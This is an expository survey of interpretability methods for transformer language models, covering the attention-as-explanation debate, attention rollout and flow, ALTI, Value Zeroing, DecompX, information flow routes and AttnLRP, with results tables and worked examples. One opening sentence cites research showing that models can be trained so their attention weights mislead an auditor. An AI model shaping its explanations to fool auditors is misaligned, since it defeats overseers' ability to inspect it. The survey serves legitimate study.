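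A wider dispute about attention had begun with LSTM classifiers that have a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. In one negative film review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that such weights are artificial because no trained model produced them, and that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one. They trained models to produce alternative weights and used these to guide a simpler classifier that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.70 with the alternative weights and 0.91 with the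 original ones, but on medical records about anaemia both worked equally well. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that training can also produce models whose weights mislead an auditor. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned whether the debate was worth pursuing, since saliency methods already score input words directly. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), neither side has definitive theoretical support. Whether attention counts as an explanation depends largely on what one wants from an explanation, but Jain and Wallace's results show that a high weight does not prove that a word caused the prediction.

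### Attention rollout and attention flow

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) of the University of Amsterdam studied how information mixes across layers. They trained a six-layer transformer on Linzen's agreement sentences to predict whether the missing verb is singular or plural, and it was right 96% of the time. The model makes its prediction from the hidden state of a special classification token, whose attention is almost uniform above the third layer. For "The key to the cabinets", the last layer's weights therefore make all the words look about equally important. Abnar (2020), in *attention flow*, explains that the earlier layers are more informative. In the first layer, the verb's position attends mostly to "key", and in the third, the classification token attends mostly to the verb's position. Information about "key" can therefore reach the classification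 token in two steps, a path that isn't visible in any single layer's weights.

Both of their methods combine the layers. They first average the attention matrices of all the heads in a layer into one matrix W, and then average W with the identity matrix I:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

The identity matrix represents the residual stream, which carries each position's hidden state forward unchanged. Attention rollout treats the entries of A as proportions of information passed on, and multiplies the matrices across layers:

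R = A_L A_(L−1) … A₁

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights along each path from an output position to an input token, then adds the products across all paths. Attention flow instead treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between the output position and the input token, with each path limited by its narrowest pipe.

Here is an invented example with two tokens and two identical layers.

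| | Attention to token 1 | Attention to token 2 | After averaging with the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Token 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10, 0.90 |

Output token 1 can draw on input token 2 through either position in the middle layer. The two methods give:

rollout = 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.41

flow = min(0.75, 0.25) + min(0.25, 0.90) = 0.50

In larger networks, paths can share a pipe, so adding up their minimum capacities would overstate the flow, and a maximum-flow algorithm is needed instead. Rollout's scores for one output token always add up to 1, in this case 0.59 for input token 1 and 0.41 for input token 2. Flow computes each score separately, so its scores need not add up to 1. Here they are 0.85 and 0.50, a total of 1.35. Dividing by this total gives 0.63 and 0.37, so flow assigns input token 2 a smaller share than rollout does, even though its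 raw score is higher.

### Comparisons with ablation and gradients

To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each input token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They also computed gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to small changes in each token's embedding. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with these two measures over 2,000 agreement sentences.

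| Compared with | Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Ablation | 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Ablation | 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | 1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gradients | 3 | −0.06 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Gradients | 6 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Both methods clearly improve on raw attention in deep layers. But in the first layer, where raw attention does apply to input tokens, it matches ablation almost as well as either method does in the last layer. The identity term, which is the only difference between raw attention and the two methods in the first layer, lowers the correlation with ablation there from 0.69 to 0.32.

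The advantage was much smaller for a compact version of BERT that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. In the last layer, correlations with gradients averaged 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow over 100 sentences.

For pronouns, Abnar and Zuidema gave two example sentences instead of correlations. They masked the pronoun and checked whether BERT's attention at that position gave more weight to the person its prediction implied. In "The author talked to Sara about [his/her] book", BERT rated "his" more likely, and both methods gave more weight to "author" than to "Sara". In "Mary convinced John of [his/her] love", it rated "her" more likely, but only flow gave more weight to "Mary". The two sentences illustrate the methods but are not evidence that flow is more reliable.

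A larger comparison gives some support to flow but not to rollout. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, masked the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the model's prediction fell. Flow did better than raw attention on four of the five text-classification datasets, and rollout did worse than raw attention on four. Several gradient-based methods usually did better than both flow and rollout.

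The theoretical basis of attention flow is also disputed. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that the flows through tokens in the same layer are Shapley values, the game-theoretic shares used earlier to split an LSTM's states. Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, a study from Saarbrücken, pointed out that this assumption can fail because tokens can compete for the same capacity further on. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht added that the maximum flow often has more than one solution. In the two-token example, at most 1.0 can leave output token 1, and input token 2's share of it can be anything from 0.15 to 0.50. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht made the solution unique by adding a penalty that keeps every flow away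 from its limits.

### What rollout and flow leave out

A head's output depends on the vectors it moves as well as on its attention weights, but both methods ignore the matrix W_OV that produces those vectors. A token with a weight of 0.8 can contribute less than one with a weight of 0.2 if its transformed vector is much shorter. The methods also leave out the feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation, and they assume that the residual stream supplies exactly half of every new hidden state. Averaging the heads gives them all equal influence, although Voita's team had shown that many hardly matter. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledged making many simplifying assumptions and urged caution in interpreting the results.

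Rollout also becomes less specific with depth. If the two-token example had 11 identical layers, both output tokens would depend on input token 2 to almost the same degree, about 0.71. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured this effect in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic and clinical data. On a scale where 0 means that all outputs have identical rollout scores and 1 means that at least two have no overlap, models with three layers scored 0.17 and models with 11 scored 0.00076. Accuracy hardly changed with depth. These models process tables instead of text, so the numbers may not apply to language models.

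Neither method accounts for which output a researcher wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which still uses rollout for image models, notes that rollout gives the same scores whichever class the model predicts. In a sentence that tests subject-verb agreement, rollout therefore cannot separate evidence for "is" from evidence for "are".

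In models that generate text, tokens can attend only to earlier ones, which biases both rollout and flow towards the start of the text, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. Metzger and colleagues extended flow to such models with a correction that gives every token the same score when all attention weights are equal. But the computation flow requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, and *AtMan* (2023) rules it out for large language models for needing too much computation. In the same paper, an adapted version of rollout had an average precision of 23.1 on a question-answering dataset, compared with 73.7 for the AtMan method, which changes the attention scores and measures the effect on the output. Other researchers still measured how tokens mix but added what the attention weights leave out, beginning with the length of the transformed vectors.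 *Order in the Court* (2021) lists this correction alongside effective attention.

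## Context mixing: measuring how tokens influence one another

Context mixing is the extent to which a token's new hidden state draws on the other tokens. To measure it, researchers at Tohoku University in Japan began in 2020 to take the length of the transformed vectors into account, and groups in Barcelona, Tilburg and Amsterdam then included more parts of the layer.

### The length of the transformed vectors

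Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, started from the sum that a head computes at position i. If f(xⱼ) is the transformed vector for token j, they score the token's contribution by the length of its term in that sum:

‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

Considering the length of a token's transformed vector as well as its attention weight helps explain why BERT appears to attend heavily to its separator marker. In 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, the marker's vector tended to be short where its weight was large (rank correlation −0.69), so the heads took little from it. Attention weights have to sum to 1, and putting them on such a token lets a head add almost nothing. BERT also has shorter vectors for frequent words. A word's frequency rank (1 being the most frequent) correlated at 0.75 with the length of its vector but at only 0.06 with its attention weight.

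The lengths also gave more accurate word matches in a German–English translation model. In the best layer, pairing each English word with its highest-scoring German word gave an error rate of 25.0%, compared with 29.8% with attention weights and 28.4% for fast_align, a dedicated word-alignment program.

The same group added the residual connection and layer normalisation in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). They compared the length of what comes from the other tokens with the length of what comes from the token itself:

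mixing ratio = ‖from others‖ / (‖from others‖ + ‖from itself‖)

Attention rollout in effect assumes a ratio of about 0.5, but in the masked language models the group tested, it was considerably lower.

### ALTI: distance from the output

In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) compared each vector in a sum with the result, instead of relying on its length, because a long vector may point in a direction that mostly cancels the others. They also avoided relying on length because a few dimensions of BERT-like hidden states hold very large numbers, which dominate the length when squared.

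Their method, ALTI, covers the attention heads, the residual connection and the layer normalisation that follows. Normalisation divides by a standard deviation σ, which would normally prevent an exact split. But if σ keeps the value it had in the actual run, everything else is linear, and the output at position i becomes one vector per token plus constants:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢ(xⱼ) + constants

For other tokens, Tᵢ(xⱼ) is the sum over heads of aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV, after normalisation. For the token itself, it also includes the residual xᵢ. ALTI then measures each vector's distance from the output by adding up the absolute differences, number by number, and turns small distances into large contributions:

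dᵢⱼ = ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢₖ)

Here is an invented example with three tokens, leaving out the constants and the residual. Their vectors add up to (3, 3).

| Token | Vector | Share by length | Share by ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| B | (1, 2) | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| C | (−3, 0) | 0.29 | 0 |

ALTI gives C a score of zero because C's vector points away from the output. Yet without C the output would be (6, 3), so C does affect it. ALTI measures how closely a token's vector resembles the output, not how much the output depends on the token.

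ALTI multiplies the layers' contribution matrices, as rollout does, to get contributions for the whole model. Ferrando and colleagues tested these by deleting tokens and measuring how much the probability of the model's prediction dropped. Comprehensiveness is the drop after deleting the highest-ranked tokens, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens, and should be small. The table gives results for BERT on film-review sentiment and on Linzen's agreement sentences. Integrated gradients, included for comparison, averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. GlobEnc combines Kobayashi's lengths with rollout and adds the layer's second normalisation.

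| Method | Sentiment: comprehensiveness | Sentiment: sufficiency | Agreement: comprehensiveness | Agreement: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.372 | 0.088 |

Comparing vectors with the output produced most of the gain over the length-based scores. When the team aggregated both kinds of score the same way and used ordinary Euclidean distance in ALTI, ALTI still scored 0.300 for comprehensiveness on sentiment, compared with 0.134 for the length-based scores. But ALTI stops before the output layer, so it cannot distinguish evidence for one answer from evidence for another. Ferrando later extended it to output scores and graphs.

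### Value Zeroing: removing a token's contribution

ALTI also leaves out the feed-forward block, which holds most of a layer's weights. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, included it by running the layer again instead of splitting it up. The study, by a team from Tilburg and Amsterdam that included Chrupała and Alishahi, was part of InDeep. For each layer and each token j, their method, Value Zeroing, works as follows:

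1. Run the layer as usual and save the output x̃ᵢ at every position.
2. Set token j's value vector to zero in every head. The value vector is what a head takes from a token before weighting it.
3. Leave the attention weights unchanged and recompute the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward block. This gives a new output x̃ᵢ^(¬j) at every position.
4. Measure how far each output has turned:

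Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(x̃ᵢ^(¬j), x̃ᵢ)

Deleting the token's whole hidden state would also have changed the attention weights, and the result would then describe a different pattern of mixing.

If we ignore the feed-forward block in the example above, removing A changes the output from (3, 3) to (−2, 2), which is at right angles to the original, so the distance is 1. Removing B gives (2, 1) and removing C gives (6, 3). These outputs point in the same direction, so B and C each score 0.05. The three measures therefore rank the tokens differently: A, C, B by length; B, A, C by ALTI; and A first, with B and C tied, by Value Zeroing.

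The tie arises because cosine distance ignores length. With Euclidean distance, the score for a layer that only added vectors would be exactly the length of the removed vector, which is Kobayashi's measure. Mohebbi and colleagues tried Euclidean distance and saw the same pattern as with cosine distance. Any advantage over vector lengths is therefore more likely to come from including the parts of the layer that lengths leave out than from the choice of distance.

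### Three tests on number agreement

To test the scores, the team needed sentences in which they knew which word should matter. They took 4,276 from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ only slightly, with one sentence grammatical and the other not, and kept half for testing. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", BERT must choose "do" over "does", and only the cue word "pictures" determines which is right. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, and 99% after further training on the task.

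The researchers first measured what share of the total score at the masked position went to the cue word. Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share in every layer than the other mixing measures did, while raw attention did worse than random scores. This comparison somewhat favours Value Zeroing because the scores in a sentence sum to 1, and measures that count the residual connection may give the masked position itself so much that little remains for the cue. The test also assumes that information travels directly from the cue to the masked position, although it can pass through another token on the way.

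The researchers then trained probes to read singular or plural from the masked position in each layer, and scored them with Voita and Titov's online coding method. If a layer draws on the cue, its output should encode number more clearly. After the model was trained further on the task, the probes' compression rose sharply at layer 4, from 1.52 to 1.72, and at layer 9, from 2.03 to 2.45. Value Zeroing also showed more use of the cue in those layers.

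To test faithfulness, the researchers blanked out each word in turn, recorded the drop in the probability of the right answer, and compared the drops with each measure's scores for the whole model. The table gives rank correlations for the original BERT and, in brackets, for the version trained on the task. The whole-model scores in the last column use rollout, unlike the layer scores for GlobEnc and ALTI.

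| Measure | Correlation with probing, by layer | Correlation with blanking out words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 (0.08) | −0.10 (−0.07) |
| Vector lengths | 0.52 (0.56) | 0.19 (0.14) |
| Lengths, residual and normalisation | 0.12 (0.17) | −0.08 (−0.17) |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 (−0.12) | −0.01 (−0.09) |
| ALTI | −0.01 (−0.12) | 0.17 (0.19) |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 (0.64) | 0.26 (0.31) |

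Value Zeroing has the highest correlation in every column, but the probing correlations rest on only 12 layers, so its lead over plain vector lengths is weak evidence that it is the better measure. A perfect correlation is unlikely because the residual stream can preserve grammatical number in a layer that mixes in nothing new. The correlations with blanking out words are low for every measure. Including more of the layer did not consistently help, since vector lengths did worse once the residual connection and normalisation were added.

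The group disputed Kobayashi's conclusion that BERT does little context mixing. They argued that the residual connection carries forward a mixture made by earlier layers, so counting it as the token's own contribution understates the role of context.

### DecompX: following the vectors to the prediction

Both ALTI and Value Zeroing reduce each token's influence to one number per layer before combining layers. *DecompX*, from researchers in Munich and Tehran, avoids this. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, write every hidden state as a sum with one vector for each token k of the original input:

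xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢ←ₖ

DecompX then carries all these vectors through the next layer separately. Attention and the residual connection only weight and add vectors, and normalisation can be treated as in ALTI. The non-linear function in the feed-forward block is harder to handle, so DecompX replaces it, for each neuron, with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the neuron's actual input and output. If the neuron turns an input of 2 into an output of 1.8, for example, every token's part of that input is multiplied by 0.9, and the parts still add up to 1.8.

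This rule can miss the influence of a token that switches a neuron off. Suppose one token contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −4, and the neuron outputs zero for any negative input. The total is −1, so the output is 0 and the rule sets both contributions to 0, even though the second token switched the neuron off.

DecompX ends by passing the vectors through the classifier, which gives each token a positive or negative score for each possible answer. The table shows how much the probability of BERT's prediction fell, on average, when the researchers masked the highest-ranked tokens. The tasks are judging film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, deciding whether a passage answers a question, and detecting hate speech.

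| Method | Film reviews | Inference | Questions | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without feed-forward blocks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

Without the classifier, DecompX falls below ALTI on two of the four tasks. Much of its lead therefore comes from including the classifier, which lets it explain a particular answer, something ALTI was not built to do. Including the feed-forward blocks helps on three tasks and makes no difference on the fourth.

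Modarressi and colleagues also tested Value Zeroing, with rollout, on RoBERTa and found that it did poorly. They attributed the conflict with earlier results to the earlier evaluation, which blanked out one word at a time. Removing either adjective from "The movie was great and amusing" may leave the prediction unchanged, so both would look unimportant. They acknowledged that their models were trained as classifiers, while Mohebbi's filled in a masked word. The objection is stronger for sentiment than for number agreement, where a single cue word determines the answer.

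### Homophones in spoken French

The Dutch group also used number agreement to test the measures on speech. In "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), the noun sounds the same in the singular and the plural. A model that transcribes the sentence can only tell that the noun needs a final s from "les", which sounds different from the singular "le".

For *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023), Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues collected 1,000 recordings of this kind that every model they studied transcribed correctly. A spoken word covers 19 time steps on average, so they zeroed the value vectors at all of a word's time steps together. They compared two kinds of model. XLSR has only an encoder, which turns the audio directly into text. OpenAI's Whisper also has a decoder, which writes the transcript word by word and can attend to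 what it has already written.

In XLSR-53, the cue word contributed most to the noun or verb in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15. In the encoder of Whisper's medium version, it contributed little more than in a network with random weights, except in a few late layers. Whisper's decoder relied heavily on the cue, but used the written "les" in its own transcript, not the sound. Value Zeroing and vector lengths gave largely the same results, while raw attention was nearly uniform.

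The group checked the result in two ways. Using probes, they found that grammatical number became much easier to detect around layer 10 in the XLSR models, where the cue's contribution was also high. The probes were less informative for Whisper's decoder, because they were very accurate even with random weights and probably just recognised the written word. Removing the cue was a more convincing check. Silencing it in the audio greatly reduced XLSR's confidence in the right form but hardly affected Whisper's, whereas blanking out the written cue in Whisper's transcript lowered Whisper's confidence.

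Later papers apply Value Zeroing to similar questions. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses it to trace which of several cues shapes a word's hidden state, and *Listening or Reading?* (2025) uses it to measure how much a speech-translation model relies on the audio, the transcript or the words it has already translated.

### Limits of the measures

Like activation patching with zeros, Value Zeroing can put a model into states that never arise on real text. Keeping the attention weights fixed limits the disturbance, but the head's output still lacks a part that later components normally receive, and a non-linear feed-forward block may respond unusually. Mohebbi and colleagues compared several distance measures but not several replacement vectors, so it is unclear how much their scores depend on the zeros.

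The scores also describe positions rather than words. In a deep layer, removing the vector at "pictures" also removes any information it has absorbed from the rest of the sentence. A high score doesn't show what information passed between tokens, either. Value Zeroing can show that "les" changed the hidden state of "livres", but it took a probe to show that the hidden state encoded number, and an intervention to show that the cue affected the transcription.

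### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons disagree about how much these measures improve on attention weights. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) computed attribution scores linking source and target words in a trained translation model, then fed them into the attention of a new model learning to translate. They rated each attribution method by how much its scores improved the new model's translations. The table gives BLEU scores for German–English, with attribution scores taken from two models and combined with the new model's own attention in two ways.

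| Source of the scores | Without scores | Attention, added | Value Zeroing, added | Attention, multiplied | Value Zeroing, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian | 25.8 | 40.5 | 41.8 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| mBART | 26.1 | 25.0 | 43.4 | 39.0 | 51.4 |

The two methods did about equally well with Marian, but Value Zeroing did much better with mBART. One reason is that mBART's attention concentrates on the last source token, much as BERT's does on its separator. These gains don't directly measure faithfulness, because the researchers computed the scores from the correct translation and supplied them during testing as well. A method could therefore do well just because its scores revealed more of that translation.

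On newer text generators, Value Zeroing's advantage over attention nearly disappears. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested nine methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They randomly removed words according to each method's scores, keeping the same expected number of words for every method. On both models, Value Zeroing's average scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness were within 0.01 of those for raw attention in the last layer. Its sufficiency score was close to the best method's. Its comprehensiveness score was slightly below random on one of the models (0.766 against 0.779) because of one dataset of yes-or-no questions. Over the other four datasets, it averaged 0.57, against 0.50 for random scores and 0.57 for attention.

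Value Zeroing is also slow, because it recomputes each layer once for every token. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, returned to attention weights to avoid this kind of repeated computation. They agree that averaging the weights over all heads is unreliable, so they learn how much each head's weights should count by removing parts of the text from a set of examples and measuring the effects. Their method performs as well as methods that need many removals for every new text. Attention weights may therefore be more useful than the earlier comparisons suggested, if experiments first establish which heads to rely on.

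## Information flow routes: finding circuits by attribution

ALTI and Value Zeroing measure how much one token's hidden state depends on another's. A circuit also specifies the heads and feed-forward blocks involved. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by patching, which requires carefully matched sentences and a new run of the model for every component tested. From 2023, researchers in Barcelona and Berlin tried to get similar information from one or two ordinary runs by calculating each component's contribution to the result instead of altering the component.

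### ALTI-Logit: splitting the score of a word

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, extended ALTI to the output layer, so that it could explain the choice of a particular word. The team, from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya and Meta, started from what each block adds to the logit of a word w:

logit(w) = x · u_w + Σₗ aₗ · u_w + Σₗ fₗ · u_w

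Here x is the embedding at the last position, aₗ and fₗ are what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer l add there, and u_w is the column of the unembedding matrix for w. If Tₗ(xⱼ) is everything the heads of layer l carry over from position j, that position adds Tₗ(xⱼ) · u_w to the logit of w.

In a deep layer, a hidden state mixes information from several input tokens, so ALTI-Logit uses ALTI's scores for the layers below to divide each contribution among them. In the paper's example, the hidden states at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The input token "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

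A word can be likely because of its topic, its frequency or its grammatical form. To isolate one reason, the team explained the difference between two words' logits, as Yin and Neubig had proposed in 2022. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a difference of 3.1 between their logits. According to ALTI-Logit, the model relies on "report", the word that determines the verb's form. Two gradient methods and a method that deletes words one at a time missed "report" and disagreed with one another.

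The team repeated this comparison on nine sets of BLiMP sentences, Linzen's agreement sentences and Wang's name task, using six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. A grammatical rule marked the word that should decide each case, and a method scored 1 if it ranked that word first, ½ if second, and so on. ALTI-Logit consistently beat the gradient and deletion methods. A simpler version that ignored the mixing of tokens did about as well overall, but ALTI-Logit was better on agreement, where the subject can be far from the verb. When a model chose the wrong form, the deciding word had usually contributed less.

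This test assumes that the model uses the word a linguist would point to. The agreement part also contained a mistake, which Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found when they rebuilt the test in Berlin for *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. The original counted the first subject in the sentence as correct even if the verb belonged to a different clause. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

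ALTI-Logit measures how much each feed-forward block adds to a logit but does not trace that amount back to the input tokens. Their scores therefore account for only part of the logit.

### Following the largest edges downwards

Ferrando then worked with Elena Voita at Meta, where he was an intern and she was a researcher. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, describe a single run of a model as a graph. Each node is the hidden state of one token after one block. Each edge is a vector that goes into a node, either through an attention head, through a feed-forward block or unchanged along the residual stream. To find the important part of the graph, they work backwards from the prediction:

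1. Run the model once and save its activations.
2. Start at the last token's final hidden state, from which the model predicts the next token.
3. Split this state into the vectors that add up to it, and give each one a share of the sum.
4. Keep the edges whose share is above a threshold τ, along with the nodes they come from.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of those nodes, down to the input embeddings.

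The shares come from ALTI's formula, applied to edges instead of tokens. An edge's closeness is the length of the sum minus the edge's distance from the sum. The edge's share is its closeness divided by the total closeness of all edges.

Suppose a hidden state after an attention block is (12, 8), which has length 12 + 8 = 20, and the threshold is 0.1. With made-up vectors for three incoming edges, the calculation is:

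| Edge | Vector | Distance from the sum | Closeness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (8, 4) | 8 | 12 | 0.60 |
| From "keys" | (4, 3) | 13 | 7 | 0.35 |
| From "cabinet" | (0, 1) | 19 | 1 | 0.05 |

The algorithm keeps the first two edges and drops the third. It then traces what went into the current token's own state and the state of "keys" one step further down. As in ALTI, a vector that points away from the sum gets a share of zero, so routes can miss a component that works by cancelling what other components have written.

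Meta released the code as part of the LM Transparency Tool, a viewer that draws the routes for a chosen prediction.

### Comparison with patched circuits

Ferrando and Voita first tried the method on two tasks with known circuits in GPT-2 small. They counted a head as active if at least one of its edges was in the route, and measured how often each head was active across many sentences.

On the name task, most of the frequently active heads belonged to the circuit that Wang's group had found. Several heads outside that circuit were active in nearly every sentence. They were just as active in sentences with three different names, so they dropped out of the results when Ferrando and Voita subtracted one set of frequencies from the other. Heads that attend to the previous token behaved the same way. The model apparently needs these heads for both kinds of sentence, so patching activations from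 one kind into the other does not reveal them.

In the second task, the model has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Michael Hanna and his co-authors had found a circuit for this by patching in activations from sentences in which the first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita extracted routes for sentences with 01 and found that the same heads were about as active, which they took to contradict the earlier study. The heads became less important only when the year ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita concluded that patching is fragile because its results depend on the contrast the researcher chooses.

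That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which compared routes for the two contrasts, not patching results. A head can be equally active for 32 and 01 while passing on different information, and patching would detect the difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still cites the experiment as evidence that the detected circuit can change substantially between 01 and 00. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) offer better support for the general point in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, where they note that the contrasting input largely defines the task. For example, if it replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

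Extracting the routes for 50 examples of the name task took 5 seconds. ACDC, an algorithm that automates patching, takes 8 minutes for the same number of examples, according to its developers. The claim that routes are about 100 times faster comes from this comparison. But ACDC is a slow method to compare against, since edge attribution patching, from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), had already reduced patching to a few passes through the model by estimating the effects instead of measuring them.

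### General patterns in Llama 2

Finding routes doesn't require matched sentences, so Ferrando and Voita could also study ordinary text. They ran Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences from a web corpus and recorded the share of every head and feed-forward block at each token.

For function words such as prepositions, the pattern of shares was similar enough to identify the word's part of speech, while nouns, verbs and other content words were mostly mixed together. The pattern depended more on the current token than on the next one, and it differed clearly between the first piece of a word and later pieces. Some heads in the lower layers specialise in joining these pieces. Llama 2 also has several heads that take most of their information from the previous token, and nearly all of them were by far the most important heads in their layers. Voita's earlier work on translation models had found the same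 kind of head using attention weights alone.

At the first full stop in a text, unlike at other tokens, nearly every attention and feed-forward block contributed almost nothing, and the hidden state passed through most of the model unchanged. For later tokens, this position functioned like the marker that opens a text. This happened even in "St. Thomas", where the full stop does not end a sentence.

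Other heads were specific to a domain. Some of the heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on ordinary text, and still other heads were important for code and for languages other than English. Ferrando and Voita checked what some of these heads write into the residual stream by breaking down their W_OV matrices and multiplying the main directions by the unembedding matrix. One code head promoted words such as "iOS", "Xcode" and "iPhone", while heads for languages other than English each promoted words from several of those languages. They found no head specific to just one of these languages, and suggested this was because Llama 2 had seen too little text in each.

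### Contribution and intervention

A researcher can extract routes for any prediction from a single run, without designing pairs of sentences. Routes also avoid the problem of backup heads, because calculating a head's contribution does not change the model.

The same fact limits what a route can establish. Like an ALTI score, it measures how closely a vector resembles a sum, not what would have happened without the vector. The model may easily replace a component with a large share, while a component with a small share may still be decisive if the next block reacts strongly to a small change in its input. Without a contrast, a route also includes everything that the model uses on all text, so it describes any particular task poorly.

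Unlike ALTI-Logit, the formula does not depend on a particular output word, so the route for "A report about the Impressionists" is the same whether one asks about "has" or "have". The threshold applies to each edge separately. An edge with a share of 0.05 therefore passes a threshold of 0.04 even if the node it feeds has a share of only 0.05 itself, in which case the whole path accounts for about 0.25%.

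Routes are most useful for quickly finding candidates for patching. The agreement with Wang's circuit suggests that the candidates are good, but it covers only one small model, and the results on Llama 2 have no comparable check.

### Relevance propagation in Berlin

Researchers in Berlin developed layer-wise relevance propagation for image classifiers in 2015, and Voita's team later used it to score the heads of translation models. The method passes a logit backwards through the network while keeping the total constant.

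This works less well in transformers. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) traced most of the unreliable scores to attention heads and layer normalisation. It therefore treated the attention weights, and the standard deviation that normalisation divides by, as fixed numbers. ALTI-Logit and information flow routes make the same simplification, which leaves out why a head attends where it does. In Wang's circuit, for example, the heads that direct the name movers' attention would get credit for what they add to the hidden state but not for directing that attention.

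Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore passed relevance through the attention weights as well. When a head multiplies a weight of 0.8 by a value of 2, and the product has a relevance of 1, the earlier rule gives all of it to the value. AttnLRP gives half to the value and half to the weight. The weight's half then continues backwards through the softmax function to the scores that produced the weight:

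Rᵢ = xᵢ (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the score for token i before softmax, sᵢ is the resulting attention weight, and R′ᵢ is the relevance of that weight. The subtraction is there because raising one score lowers all the other weights. This step does not keep total relevance constant, because some of softmax's output doesn't come from any input. Even if all the scores are zero, softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N.

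To test the scores, the team removed tokens from the input in order of relevance. If the scores are accurate, the model's confidence should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. The first two columns of the table give the area between the confidence curves for these two orders. The other two give the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in the text.

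| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Relevance propagation, fixed attention | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

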